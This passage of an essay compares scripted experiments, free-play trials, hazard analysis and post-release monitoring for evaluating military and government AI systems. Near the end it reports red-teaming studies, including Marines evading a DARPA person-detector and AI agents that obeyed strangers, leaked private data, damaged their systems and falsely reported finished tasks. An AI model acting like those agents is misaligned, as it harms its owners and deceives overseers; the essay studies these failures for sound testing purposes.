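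Unrecorded reasons for switching on the AI cause more trouble. A crew might use the AI only when a target looked easy, which would make it seem better than it was. Another crew might save it for emergencies, which would make a useful system look harmful. Careful debriefs would uncover some of these reasons, but crews often could not say exactly why they switched it on.

### What a designed experiment leaves out

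The main reply to the statisticians is that planners can vary only the factors they think of. In his 2010 guidance, Gilmore asks for operators as well as engineers to help choose those factors. In his 2013 memo, he tells testers to look beyond the requirements documents, because the fleet will use systems in other conditions and against other threats. This is good advice, but it applies more naturally to conditions than to purposes. Varying the weather, terrain and launchers would not reveal that the helicopter crews were using the system to find targets. Planners would see the danger almost at once if they added the crew's purpose as a factor, with "avoid threats" and "find targets" as its levels, but to do that, one of them must already have thought of the unintended use.

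Testers also usually order crews to use the system, but the statistical analysis doesn't require this. Testers could vary whether crews have access to the AI and let the crews decide whether and how to use it.

Researchers at IDA, the institute where Lillard and Freeman worked, have acknowledged other limits. They warn that autonomous systems can meet too many situations, and respond to them too irregularly, for designed experiments to guarantee adequate coverage. They expect the number of possibilities to grow even faster when people share perception and decisions with the machine, and they call for much more experimentation and discovery during development. Wojton and Avery (2019) write in *Statistical Design & Analysis Challenges in Defense Testing* that testers often cannot control important variables, and that unrecorded variables may affect the results.

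Some advocates of designed experiments accept part of the case for letting participants act freely. In slides on combining such experiments with operational tests, the Army Evaluation Center treats "free play" by friendly forces as a requirement and tells testers to accept more variable data as a result. This freedom covers tactics rather than new uses for the equipment, but it shows that an experimenter need not dictate every action.

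### Mixed designs

Testers can alternate free periods with scripted ones. DOT&E's *Design of Experiments* includes a worked example with a similar structure, a test of an artillery howitzer. The plan fixes the conditions of 96 missions, but the testers need 160 to measure reliability. They use the other 64 for special cases, such as emergency firings, which the test officer inserts where they are realistic. That freedom belongs to the officer, not the gun crew, but testers of an AI-enabled system could let crews carry out such missions as they liked.

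The order of the periods matters because people learn during a test. A crew that has followed a script for a week may keep following it afterward, and one that has played freely may bring new habits into the scripted runs. Testers can start half the crews with the free period and half with the scripted one, then compare them. The scripted periods show how well the system performs in chosen conditions, and the free ones may turn up new uses. Neither reliably estimates how often those uses will occur in service, especially if crews keep seeing the official use in the script.

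If testers would rather not interrupt the crews, they can record the conditions and allow for them afterwards. The usual tool is a mixed-effects model, which accounts for results that come in groups. Mobility Engineering Technology's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* describes a drone whose radar must locate ships to within 250 metres. The testers collect data at various distances on six days over a month. The sea and air differ from day to day, so results from the same day tend to be good or bad together. The model estimates how far each day's results depart from the overall average and separates that from the effect of distance.

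In a free-play trial, the crews would form groups as well as the days:

result = overall average + effect of the AI + effects of recorded conditions + crew's deviation + day's deviation + chance.

With the model, analysts can avoid treating twenty runs by one crew as though they came from twenty crews. The crew term also reduces the risk that a very skilled crew that uses the AI constantly will make the AI look better than it is. Some of that bias can remain, because the usual model assumes that a crew's skill is unrelated to how often it uses the AI, and a crew that never turns the AI off provides no runs without it for comparison. The model also does not remove the effect of reasons for using the AI that change from run to run and are not logged, such as a crew's judgement that a particular target will be easy. If no crew used the AI at night, the model's estimate for night comes from its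 assumptions rather than from data.

Random assignment keeps crews' unrecorded reasons for using the AI from confounding the comparison. Testers choose at random which crews get access to the AI, but leave every crew free to do the mission as it likes. They then compare all missions from both groups, including those on which crews with access left the AI off. If they counted only the missions on which crews with access chose to use it, the confounding would return.

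With few crews, one group might be more skilled by chance. The National Research Council suggests giving operators a preliminary test and using the scores to balance the groups. Testers can also send a crew from each group over the same ground in the same weather. The National Academies explain that this technique, called blocking, helps most when natural variation has a large effect on performance.

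The comparison measures the effect of issuing the AI, whatever crews do with it: good uses, bad uses and neglect all count. Suppose that 60% of missions succeed in the group with access and 50% in the group without, so that access raises the success rate by 10 points. If crews with access use the AI on half their missions, and it makes no difference when they leave it off, its effect on the missions where they use it is

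0.10 / 0.5 = 0.20,

or 20 points. That second figure is less secure than the first. A crew might take more risks simply because it knows that it could switch on the AI, and then access would matter even with the switch off. Nor can either figure show what the crews used the AI for. A helpful use and a dangerous one could cancel out, so testers still need observers and logs.

Finally, testers can follow each free-play discovery with a scripted test. They can repeat the earlier comparison of crews with the threat detector on and off, but also vary whether it is day or night and whether the vehicle is a launcher or a tractor. This could show that the detector leads crews to attack tractors mainly at night, when they can't see what they are aiming at. The scripted test needs new runs, because an analyst who searches hundreds of hours of recordings will find some striking patterns that arose by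 chance. It measures how dangerous a use is once crews adopt it, but not how many crews will adopt it. Crews ordered to hunt with the detector may also be more or less careful than crews that thought of the idea themselves.

Testers who can afford only one of these additions should usually randomize access to the AI if their main question is whether to buy it, because this comes closest to measuring what a commander gets by issuing it. If they are more worried about a dangerous use, they should keep the money for a scripted follow-up. Recording the conditions is worthwhile in either case, since the log is cheap compared with the flights.

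### A comparison that would settle the dispute

The defence statisticians support their case largely with worked examples and case studies. These show convincingly that averages mislead and confounded tests waste money, but not how many unintended uses a designed experiment would miss, or how many a free-play trial would find with the same crews and hours.

A direct comparison would start with one AI-enabled system and two teams of testers with equal budgets. One team would run a designed experiment, with operators helping to choose the factors, and the other would run a free-play trial. Crews would be randomly assigned to the teams. Before the system's release, each team would submit a sealed list of the unintended uses it expected and its predictions of performance in various conditions. After the system had been in service for a year, judges who did not know which team had written which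 list would compare the predictions with what users had done. They would count wrong predictions as well as correct ones, since a team could otherwise score well by listing every use it could imagine.

If the free-play team predicted more of the serious uses, that would justify its share of the budget, even if its performance estimates were worse. If the experimenters predicted just as many, free play would be hard to justify for discovery, because the experimenters' method would also give better estimates. A third team could run a mixed design to check whether splitting the hours leaves too few for either purpose. The comparison would need more than one system, because a single system might produce only two or three serious uses in a year.

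Testers could not ethically run this comparison on an armed helicopter. If either team found that crews were likely to attack tractors, the designers would have to fix the detector before release, and nobody would learn whether the prediction was right. A better subject would be a system whose misuse would do little harm, such as an assistant that summarises maintenance reports. Testers could release it unchanged to several units.

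## The case for predicting misuse beforehand and monitoring use after release

A few analysts could probably list the likely misuses of the threat detector in two weeks, without any test flights. If the list were good enough, designers could block the dangerous uses, or train crews to avoid them, before any free-play trial. Other critics of such trials doubt that analysts or a handful of crews can anticipate what thousands of users will do over several years. They would release the system gradually and monitor how people use it.

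### Working out misuse on paper

The analysis starts from the intended use, a statement of who will use the system, for what and where. The detector's statement might be "warns helicopter crews of weapons that could hit them, so that they can turn away." Analysts then look for hazards. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for the US Defense Department, defines a hazard as a real or potential condition that can lead to harm. Risk combines the severity of the resulting mishap with its probability. For example, frequent false alarms on a display that gunners can see are a hazard, and the risk depends on how often a gunner fires because of one and what the gunner fires at.

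A use-related hazard analysis covers hazards from how people use a system, as well as from parts that break. For each person who receives the output, analysts ask which decisions it could influence, what would happen if it were wrong, and what would prevent the harm. The US Food and Drug Administration expects makers of medical devices to do this analysis, then watch representative users attempt the tasks in which a mistake could cause serious harm. For cars, the standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera blinded by low sun or a driver who relies on a steering aid to drive the car.

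A short analysis of the detector might produce this table.

| Who gets the alarm | What they might use it for | How it goes wrong | Possible control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack crew | Finding vehicles to shoot | They fire at a tractor | Keep alarms off the weapon sight |
| Transport crew | Landing where it is silent | A launcher it missed is nearby | Teach how often silence is wrong |
| Troops listening on the radio | Choosing a safe road | It can't sense mines | Forbid relaying silence as "all clear" |
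| Intelligence staff | Mapping enemy positions by counting alarms | The map shows farms | Attach the false-alarm rate to every report |

The misuse in the first row comes from the CDAO's own example, which is awkward for supporters of free play. To predict it, an analyst needs to know only that the detector points at things on the ground and that attack crews look for things on the ground. A trial may be unable to catch the misuse in the last row, since the mistake happens in an office far from the range, possibly weeks later.

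But the analyst can't say whether crews will hunt with the detector on one flight in ten or one in ten thousand, and designers need a rough idea of how often because every control has drawbacks. Keeping alarms off the weapon sight, for example, slows a crew that has to shoot at a launcher before it fires. The table also doesn't show whether the controls will work. A crew under pressure may look at the alarm display, work out the direction and swing the gun by hand.

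Some uses are also very hard to imagine from a desk. Suppose the detector sounds at the squadron's own fuel lorries, and pilots start using it to find the refuelling point in fog. The alarm will mislead them if someone has moved the lorries, or if it is responding to a launcher. To predict this, an analyst would have to know that the detector responds to the lorries and that pilots refuel in fog.

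Defenders of analysis reply that analysts can supplement their own imaginations by interviewing crews, reading accident reports on similar equipment and hiring red teams, specialists who deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Kapusta and colleagues suggest a database of hazards common to AI-enabled systems, which would let one programme learn from unexpected problems in another. An AI model could also list hundreds of possible misuses in an afternoon, though somebody would still have to decide which ones need a control. These aids should help most with familiar kinds of misuse. An unfamiliar use, such as using a detector to find lorries in fog, would enter the database only after a squadron had tried it.

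ISO 21448 allows for this limit. It distinguishes hazardous situations that engineers have identified from those they haven't, and calls for developers to look for the unidentified ones through testing and later through experience on the road.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act legally requires this kind of analysis from providers, the companies that develop AI systems and put them on the market. This requirement applies to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in law enforcement and medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, a provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of the intended use. It must then evaluate the risks that may arise under both that use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", along with other risks found in monitoring data after release, and adopt measures to deal with them.

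Those measures have a sensible order of preference. Providers should first remove or reduce a risk through design as far as technically feasible, then add controls for what they can't remove, and give users information and, where appropriate, training. For the detector, making the weapon sight inaccessible would come before adding a paragraph to the manual.

The Act's explanatory note on foreseeable misuse, on the European Commission's *Recital 65* page, describes it as use outside the intended purpose that one may reasonably expect from "readily predictable human behaviour". Hunting with the detector would probably qualify, but finding fuel lorries in fog probably would not. Providers must warn users about known or foreseeable circumstances that may lead to risks. The recital encourages them to consider giving the system additional training against foreseeable misuse, but doesn't require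 it. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness, and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, reads the duty to anticipate misuse as a product of precaution and proportionality, so a provider has to think ahead, but only as far as is reasonable.

The step on adopting measures refers only to the risks of the intended use, but a later paragraph and the recital also cover misuse, so a provider would be unwise to rely on this small gap. The testing rules have a more important limit. They require tests to show that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose, against metrics and thresholds that the provider has set in advance. A provider can meet that requirement with a scripted test and address misuse only in written analysis.

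The Act allows tests in real-world conditions before a system goes on sale. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60*, the provider needs a plan approved by the national authority. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan is automatically approved where national law permits. The test may last six months and be extended once for up to six more. But the Act defines such a test as temporary testing of a system "for its intended purpose". A hospital could still study reliance by letting nurses decide when to consult a diagnostic aid. A trial meant to draw out other uses does not fit this definition well, and a cautious lawyer might advise against it.

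Providers have time to prepare. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the risk-management duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It kept the general starting date of 2 August 2026 for real-world testing, which it extended to more products. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. On that wording, an old system could remain exempt even if new users put it to a dangerous new use, as long as its design had not changed significantly.

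The helicopter detector falls outside all of this because the European Commission lists systems designed exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes among the Act's exemptions. Because of the word "exclusively", a version sold to civilian rescue services wouldn't be exempt. The legal site Verfassungsblog also points out that the line between national security and ordinary public security is hard to draw in practice.

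One part of the July 2026 law, which took effect on 2 December 2026, combines prediction with monitoring. It bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for that purpose, as well as other systems if such output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The safeguards must take foreseeable misuse into account and must also correct misuse that people observe or report, even if the provider didn't predict it. The European Parliament and Council give cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse as examples of safeguards against foreseeable misuse, and detecting abuse and acting on complaints as examples of correcting it after release.

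### Releasing a system in stages

One argument for monitoring after release is that normal testing can't cover every context in which an autonomous system might have to make a decision. Tate (2019) makes this argument in *Assured Dependability for Autonomous Systems* and proposes evidence-based licensure as an alternative. A certifying authority licenses the system for defined conditions and widens the licence as evidence of dependable behaviour accumulates. The model for this is the driving licence, which lets someone drive a car but not a motorcycle or a heavy lorry. Sometimes the authority would license only a particular combination of people and machine.

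Licensing depends on evidence about why the system acts as it does. If a robot vehicle hits a tree, Tate wants instruments that show whether it failed to detect the tree, failed to recognise it, lacked the information that trees are solid, planned a bad path, or steered into it to avoid something worse. An authority that knows the system is acting for the right reasons can have some confidence in how it will act in untested situations. This is a demanding standard for the machine, and the instruments would not show the crew's reasons for acting.

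Porter and colleagues' hospital-style release, which they call graded autonomy with limited capability fielding, follows the same principle. As a system performs well, evaluators move it to riskier functions and lower levels of supervision. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems also calls for iterative evaluation as capabilities grow.

A staged release of the detector might begin with the alarm silenced, so that engineers can compare what the device would have flagged with what was there. Two transport squadrons would then get the audible alarm, with an instructor aboard at first. Other transport squadrons would follow, and attack squadrons would come last because their mistakes do the most damage. The silent stage would reveal the sensor's errors but not the unintended uses that crews would find for it. Leaving attack squadrons until last would also delay finding the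 most dangerous use.

Choosing careful volunteers as the first users will keep the early stages safe, but they are less likely than a typical squadron to take the shortcuts that the monitors need to see. A compromise is to start with volunteers and draw the second group at random.

Some invented figures illustrate the benefits and drawbacks of staging. Suppose crews misuse the detector harmfully on one flight in 1,000, and commanders need three weeks after the first case to recognise the misuse and restrict it.

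| | Flights a week | Average wait for the first case | Further cases before the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release to the whole fleet | 5,000 | 1.4 days | 15 |
| Release to two squadrons | 200 | 5 weeks | 0.6 |

The small release avoids most of the harm and delays the warning by about a month, which seems worthwhile. But if a misuse occurs on one flight in 100,000, the two squadrons would wait nearly ten years on average to see a single case. They would almost certainly see none during the first stage, and the whole fleet would then see one about every 20 weeks. A successful first stage is therefore little evidence about rare misuses, so monitoring has to continue after full release.

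### When to restrict or withdraw a system

Monitors need to decide in advance what will make them stop, because later the decision-makers will have a delivery schedule to protect and a plausible explanation for each odd event. For the detector, commanders might agree to return to the previous stage if any crew fires at a harmless object after an alarm. They might also agree to open an inquiry if crews turn their weapons towards more than one alarm in a hundred, which would give them a chance to act before anyone is hurt.

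*Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, a responsible AI (RAI) checklist for US defence projects, recommends that project teams set up procedures to monitor a system for novel uses, to deactivate it or return to an earlier version if it behaves in unintended ways, and to retire it automatically under stated conditions. Teams should also watch for people combining the system with new technology for purposes outside its scope. They should record near misses in a shared repository so that other projects can learn from them.

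The checklist doesn't supply thresholds, and an organisation could tick every item with a monitoring procedure that nobody reads. The checklist also quotes a Pentagon rule that requires a new senior review of an autonomous weapon if its intended mission set changes substantially. That rule wouldn't apply to hunting with the detector, because the detector isn't a weapon and crews who improvise don't change the intended mission on paper.

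A new use is harder to reverse than a software update. Engineers can remove a faulty update overnight, but crews who have learned that the detector finds vehicles will remember it. If the old version also finds vehicles, restoring it will not prevent them from using it that way.

### Recording what happens

Staged release depends on good records. Porter and colleagues recommend self-recording systems for trials, and these could also record real missions. The records could help commanders choose when to use a system and help engineers improve the whole fleet.

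Two obstacles are more contractual and bureaucratic than technical. The forces must own the rights to the data, and Porter and colleagues report that manufacturers' proprietary claims had already made several otherwise transparent systems black boxes to testers. The forces must also know which systems contain AI before they can monitor them. When the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center asked procurement programmes that involved AI to identify themselves, none replied, although the centre itself had counted several hundred. Budgets and politics may have contributed to the lack of replies.

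Software companies can monitor use more easily, because a chatbot's provider usually runs the system on its own computers and receives every request. A company loses this advantage when it publishes a model's weights (the numbers that define it) and users run the model themselves. The European Parliament and Council accept that how a system is distributed, including open-source release, affects which corrective measures are reasonable.

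### Searching usage logs for unexpected uses

Nobody can read millions of conversations, and a keyword search finds only the uses that somebody thought of. Anthropic's Clio, which the company made public in December 2024, uses AI models to sort conversations with its chatbot Claude by what people are doing. The method works roughly as follows:

1. A model reads each conversation in a large sample and writes a short description of what the user wanted, leaving out names and other private details.
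2. Software converts each description into a list of numbers, arranged so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. A clustering program groups the descriptions that lie close together.
4. A model reads examples from each group, compares them with examples from outside it, and writes a title and summary.
5. The software drops groups with too few users or conversations, and a model checks the remaining summaries for private information.
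6. A model arranges the groups into a hierarchy, from broad subjects down to narrow tasks, which analysts can browse.

Analysts then look for groups that don't belong. The method's great advantage over a hazard analysis is that nobody has to name a use in advance. But the models' descriptions may be wrong or too vague. For example, "helping with a schedule" could describe work on a dentist's appointments or a stalker's notes.

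A similar search is possible with helicopter logs, even though they contain no requests in plain English. The software could describe each alarm by what happened in the next thirty seconds, such as a turn away, a change of height, a radio call or a movement of the gun, and then group similar sequences. If the gun repeatedly swings towards the source in one group, that pattern would be worth discussing with the crews.

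Once analysts know about a misuse, they can search for it directly, though this will also produce false alarms. Suppose 100 flights in 100,000 involve hunting, and a search program flags 90% of those and 1% of the others. It flags 90 real cases and 999 innocent ones, so about one flag in twelve is right. Reviewers then have 1,089 flights to check instead of 100,000, but a flag alone is not enough evidence to discipline a crew.

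Analysts also need a record of the intended use to compare the groups with. One sentence is enough for the detector, but no single sentence can describe the intended use of a chatbot that people may use for almost anything lawful, so analysts end up calling whatever surprises them "unexpected". A licence of the kind Tate describes would help, because it states the permitted conditions. The assurance claims of Kapusta and colleagues, which are explicit, evidence-backed statements about a system, would also help. Their main claim covers acceptable risk only "while operating within its defined scope", so a team that records the scope precisely also knows when the claim stops applying.

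Privacy protection makes unintended uses harder to discover. If analysts can see only groups of 100 or more users, they will miss a dangerous trick that has spread to 60 people, and most tricks start with a few. Lowering the minimum makes it easier to identify individuals. Military crews who suspect that commanders will use the logs for discipline may switch the recorder off or hide their shortcuts, and the monitors will learn less. The forces could promise not to punish honest mistakes found in the logs, though they could hardly promise the same for deliberate abuse.

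### Learning after the harm

The main objection to monitoring is that someone must be harmed, or at least endangered, before the monitors learn anything. A farmer on a tractor has not agreed to take part in a staged release. Supporters reply that some exposure is unavoidable, because every system enters service with undiscovered uses, however long its trial. Kapusta and colleagues accept that testers may not be able to cover even all the foreseeable uses, and they make any declaration of assurance conditional on continued work to maintain it.

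That argument supports monitoring every system, but it doesn't justify skipping a trial on a range, where the crew's missile is simulated. Monitoring comes closest to replacing a trial when mistakes do little harm and can be reversed, as with an assistant that summarises maintenance reports, and when the provider can change the system within hours. For an armed helicopter, the provider has to rely more on prediction and trials.

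Researchers could use records of past systems to measure how much prediction and monitoring each contribute. They would choose systems whose makers wrote a hazard analysis before release, then collect the serious unintended uses discovered in service. For each use, they would check whether the analysis had listed it, whether the makers had tried to prevent it, when it first occurred, and how long the monitors took to notice it. They should also count near misses, because otherwise a system that avoided harm by luck would appear to have been well analysed.

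If the analyses had listed most of the serious uses and the controls had worked, free play would have little left to discover. If analysts had listed uses but failed to prevent them, the controls would need to be tested with ordinary crews. Unlisted uses that appeared within the first few weeks would favour free-play trials, since a trial of similar length might have caught them. If most of the unlisted uses took a year to appear, or arose only after the system was used with new equipment or against a new enemy, monitoring would be a better use of the money, provided that the monitors had noticed these uses before much harm was done.

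## Whether free use finds what scripted tests miss

A well-known example of people finding a weakness in a military AI system through free use comes from DARPA's Squad X programme. According to DARPA's *Squad X*, the programme aimed to make infantry squads more aware of their surroundings by giving them sensors and autonomous machines. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon policy analyst, tells the story in *Four Battlegrounds*. A DARPA team spent six days training its system to detect people, using a group of Marines as subjects. Business Insider reports that the Marines then devised a game. They put the robot in the middle of a traffic circle, and eight of them tried to touch it without being detected.

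Eight Marines all beat a DARPA robot's system, according to the book passages quoted in HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick*. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, giggling as they went, and another walked disguised as a fir tree, using branches he had stripped from one. The passages rely on one witness, whom the excerpt calls only "Phil".

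A scripted test would probably have found the weakness, but not the somersault trick. HotHardware describes the algorithm as trained to detect people walking. If the test plan had included people crawling, crouching and half hidden, the engineers would have seen the algorithm miss them, and any soldier who helped write the plan would have mentioned camouflage. To fix the sensor, the engineers need to know that it depends on a person's walk, and it hardly matters which trick revealed this. But the Marines needed just a day, according to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, and nobody had to write a plan.

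Eight misses out of eight is fairly strong evidence, even from such a small group. A sensor that caught 31% of these approaches would miss all eight only about one time in twenty (0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05). The real uncertainty is larger, because two Marines under the same box count as one attempt rather than two. The result also applies only to people who were trying to fool the sensor.

That last point limits what we can learn about free-play trials from Squad X, because the Marines were playing opponents, not operators. An opponent has a single goal and gains by being surprising, whereas an operator adopts a new use because it helps finish a job. To learn about operators, the DARPA team would have had to send squads on patrol with the sensor and watch how they used it. For example, the squads might have used it to count their own people back into camp and missed anyone who crawled in.

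### Chatbots at work

In *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI*, Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024) write that operators "consistently surprise designers" by how they use or fail to use equipment, even when it contains no AI. They also point out that tests of most systems can involve tens of human participants at best. Office software is an exception, because an organisation can give it to thousands of people to use in their normal work.

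The US Air Force allowed fully open use of NIPRGPT, a chatbot on the Pentagon's unclassified network, with a security limit on the data that people could enter. In June 2024 it opened the chatbot to military personnel, civilian employees and contractors with a standard defence identity card, and asked them for feedback. Five months later, officials told DefenseScoop that NIPRGPT was "a research experiment" and that they did not expect it to be the tool that went forward.

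According to MeriTalk, the three main uses by then were summarising documents, drafting documents and helping with computer code. None of these is surprising, since the Air Force Research Laboratory's launch announcement, *Department of the Air Force launches NIPRGPT*, had already suggested correspondence, background papers and code. The most common uses of a tool will nearly always be ones its designers expected. Surprises are more likely among the rare uses, which a list of the top three leaves out.

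The Air Force may have learned more than that. When it was shutting NIPRGPT down, a spokesperson said insights from the chatbot had been "foundational" in shaping requirements, guardrails and governance, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*. Some of those guardrails may have been a response to a use nobody had planned, but the statement includes no example. The Pentagon now has a second chance to record the rare uses, because it is encouraging staff to experiment in the same way with GenAI.mil, the department-wide chatbot it unveiled in December 2025.

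Civilian governments have run similar trials with Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Microsoft's office programs. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluation of the whole-of-government trial of Copilot for Microsoft 365* (2024) covers Australia's trial, which came first. The British trial ran from 30 September to 31 December 2024 with 20,000 government employees, according to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025). The organisers collected figures on how many people adopted the assistant and how they used it, along with qualitative evidence. Thomas and Woolgar (2025), in *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report*, write that evaluators at the Department for Business and Trade, which had 1,000 of the licences, examined risks as well as benefits and looked for groups of staff that might benefit more than others.

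Usage figures do not measure benefit, since somebody may open the assistant every morning and save no time. The Department for Work and Pensions also compared users with non-users. Technology Record's *UK government trial finds Microsoft 365 Copilot boosts job satisfaction* reports the department's estimates that, on a seven-point scale, users' job satisfaction was 0.56 points higher and their ratings of their own work's quality were 0.49 points higher. But the department had not allocated licences at random, had no measurements from before the trial, and relied on self-reports. If the people who got licences were already 0.3 points happier for reasons the analysts couldn't adjust for, more than half of the difference in satisfaction had nothing to do with Copilot. The quality ratings were also only staff's opinions of their own work. To measure quality, the department would have needed somebody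 to mark the documents without knowing who had used the assistant.

A scripted test could have measured some of these benefits better. Evaluators could give two randomly chosen groups the same report to summarise, one group with the assistant and one without, then time them and mark the summaries. The open trial was the right method for learning whether staff would still be using the assistant in the third month, and for what, because a scripted test could not show that.

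The three-month trial with twenty thousand people was a weaker method for finding unintended uses, because evaluators usually record adoption rates and satisfaction scores, which can't show what those uses were. The participants almost certainly did some things that Microsoft had not planned for. Suppose a manager pasted in twelve staff appraisals and asked which three people the team could best do without. The usage figures would show one more document summarised, and the designers would learn of the request only if somebody searched the logs by purpose, as Clio does, or the manager mentioned it in an interview.

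### People told to find faults

Organisers find more faults when they ask participants to look for them. The Pentagon's CDAO worked with Humane Intelligence, a technology nonprofit, to run a pilot called Crowdsourced AI Red-Teaming, in which participants probed chatbots for use in military medicine. The office wanted "a wide variety of perspectives and disciplines", a spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2025). The participants identified more than 800 vulnerabilities, according to MeriTalk's *CDAO Identifies More Than 800 Medical AI Vulnerabilities*.

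Some of the problems were biases, and a script can catch many of those. Testers can change the patient's age or sex in an otherwise identical case and see whether the advice changes when it shouldn't. A script is less likely to catch advice that sounds sensible but is dangerous for one unusual patient, unless a clinician who has met such a patient helps write it. The CDAO seems to see the open sessions as a way to write better scripts. Fox reports in *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets* that it plans to use the findings to develop repeatable test datasets for later models. This is sensible because once people have found a fault, a computer can check for it in every new version.

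In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six AI agents, which are programs built on language models that can take actions as well as answer questions. Each agent ran around the clock on its own virtual computer and had email, a chat channel, a memory and the ability to run commands. In a short structured phase, the agents sent greetings to members of the laboratory. Twenty AI researchers then used the agents however they liked for two weeks and were encouraged to try to break them.

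Shapira and colleagues describe eleven cases of failure. Agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, disclosed private information, used computing resources without limit, damaged the systems they ran on, accepted false identities and passed unsafe habits to one another. Several reported finishing tasks they had not finished. One agent tried to get rid of a message, disabled its own email program and reported success, although its owner could still see the message in the mailbox.

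A competent test planner would have caught some of these failures. Whether an agent obeys strangers is an obvious thing to check, and many of the researchers began with a specific question like this, so their sessions were rather like improvised test cases. Other failures would have been easy to miss. One agent refused a direct request for a private number but later disclosed it during another task. The agent would have passed a scripted test containing only the direct request. In the email case, a planner might well have tested whether the agent could keep a secret, but would have had little reason to check afterwards that the email still worked.

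The researchers also saw helpful behaviour that nobody had set up. One researcher had sent similar requests to two agents. When the agents' owner told them to check their email, they posted summaries of what they had been doing, and one warned the other that the requests looked suspicious. The agents then agreed on a more cautious policy. This behaviour emerged because they shared a channel and had been dealing with the same person for days, so a test of one agent at a time could not have produced it.

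However, the participants were AI researchers looking for faults, so the study resembles Squad X more than it does a trial with ordinary operators. The agents were also unfinished. Their scheduled tasks often failed to run, and the team upgraded the underlying software partway through the two weeks. Newer models have since replaced the two that the agents used. Shapira and colleagues say they were not trying to estimate how often agents fail.

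### Software testing with and without prepared cases

Nobody ran a scripted test alongside any of these trials for comparison. Software engineers have compared free and scripted testing under controlled conditions, but with testers rather than operators. In what they call "exploratory testing", testers invent each test as they go, using the last result to choose the next. The alternative is to prepare test cases that set out the inputs, steps and expected results in advance.

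Itkonen and Mäntylä (2013), in *Are Test Cases Needed?*, repeated an experiment that they and a colleague had published in 2007. In both experiments, students tested jEdit, an open-source text editor that contained its original defects and others the researchers had planted. Each student tested one set of features using test cases they had written and another set without test cases. Afzal, Ghazi and colleagues (2014), in *An experiment on the effectiveness and efficiency of exploratory testing*, had 24 professionals and 46 students test the same editor, but each person used only one of the two methods.

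| Experiment | Testers | Time allowed | Defects per tester, no prepared cases | Defects per tester, prepared cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2007 experiment | 79 students | 90 minutes, plus time beforehand to write cases | 7.04 | 6.37 |
| Itkonen and Mäntylä | 51 students | No limit | 5.47 | 6.06 |
| Afzal and colleagues | 24 professionals, 46 students | 90 minutes, including writing the cases | 8.34 | 1.83 |

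Neither of the first two experiments found a statistically significant difference, and their results point in opposite directions. Itkonen and Mäntylä suggest that the time limit in 2007 kept students from getting the full benefit of their prepared cases. In the third experiment, testers with prepared cases found far fewer defects, but they had to write the cases within the same 90 minutes. The 2007 students had spent an average of seven hours writing theirs beforehand. Afzal and colleagues therefore showed that writing cases is a poor use of a short session, but not that good cases, once written, find fewer defects.

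The replication comes closest to answering whether free testing finds what scripted testing misses. Of the 46 different defects the students found, 38 turned up in both free testing and testing with prepared cases, two only in free testing, and six only with prepared cases. The difference between two and six is small enough to be chance, since eight tosses of a fair coin split at least that unevenly about 29% of the time.

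Testing time differed far more. Students recorded an average of 4.6 hours testing without prepared cases and 19.5 hours with them, 14.1 of which they spent writing the cases. For the same money, a manager could use about four free testers instead of one with a script. The gap narrows if a company reuses its cases. Spread over ten versions of the program, writing them adds only 1.4 hours to each round, for a total of about 6.8 hours per round, compared with 4.6 without cases. But rerunning the same cases mostly shows whether something that used to work has broken, so a team looking for surprises needs new tests.

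Afzal and colleagues also sorted the defects by how hard they were to trigger. Defects that appear only when the tester combines two or more inputs made up 35% of the reports from free testers, compared with 21% of those from testers with prepared cases. Free testers filed 30 reports of defects that need three or more inputs, compared with 2 from the other group. This fits the idea that free testers can follow up at once when they notice something odd. However, the testers with prepared cases had so little time that they may have started with the easy functions and never reached the rest. The 2007 experiment, which gave people time to prepare, found no significant difference in the kinds of defect.

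The replication also shows why a large number of findings can mislead. Without prepared cases, the 51 students made about 279 valid reports (51 × 5.47), but these covered only 40 different defects, so each defect was reported about seven times on average. If participants in the Pentagon's medical pilot overlapped to the same degree, their 800 findings would amount to a little over 100 separate problems. Chatbots and text editors fail in different ways, so this is not a reliable estimate, but it is a reason to ask how the organisers counted.

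DevelopSense's *Defect Detection Efficiency*, a practitioner's critique, finds serious problems in the 2007 study and objects to the common habit of treating exploratory testing as a technique. The later experimenters tried to address this by teaching or telling all their testers to use the same basic techniques, so the groups differed mainly in whether they planned on paper first. But most of the testers were still students, working on one small program that they could understand in an afternoon.

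Itkonen and Mäntylä also describe a case much closer to a free-play trial. A large company had two days to test a web publishing system before release. It used 14 testers, mainly ordinary users, who had had two days of training in exploratory testing. They reported about 150 defects, and the company held back the release. Fixing the 65 most critical took three months. Developers were still changing the system and had documented little of it, so a scripted test would have been hard to write in time. But the system had so many defects that almost any method would have found enough to stop the release.

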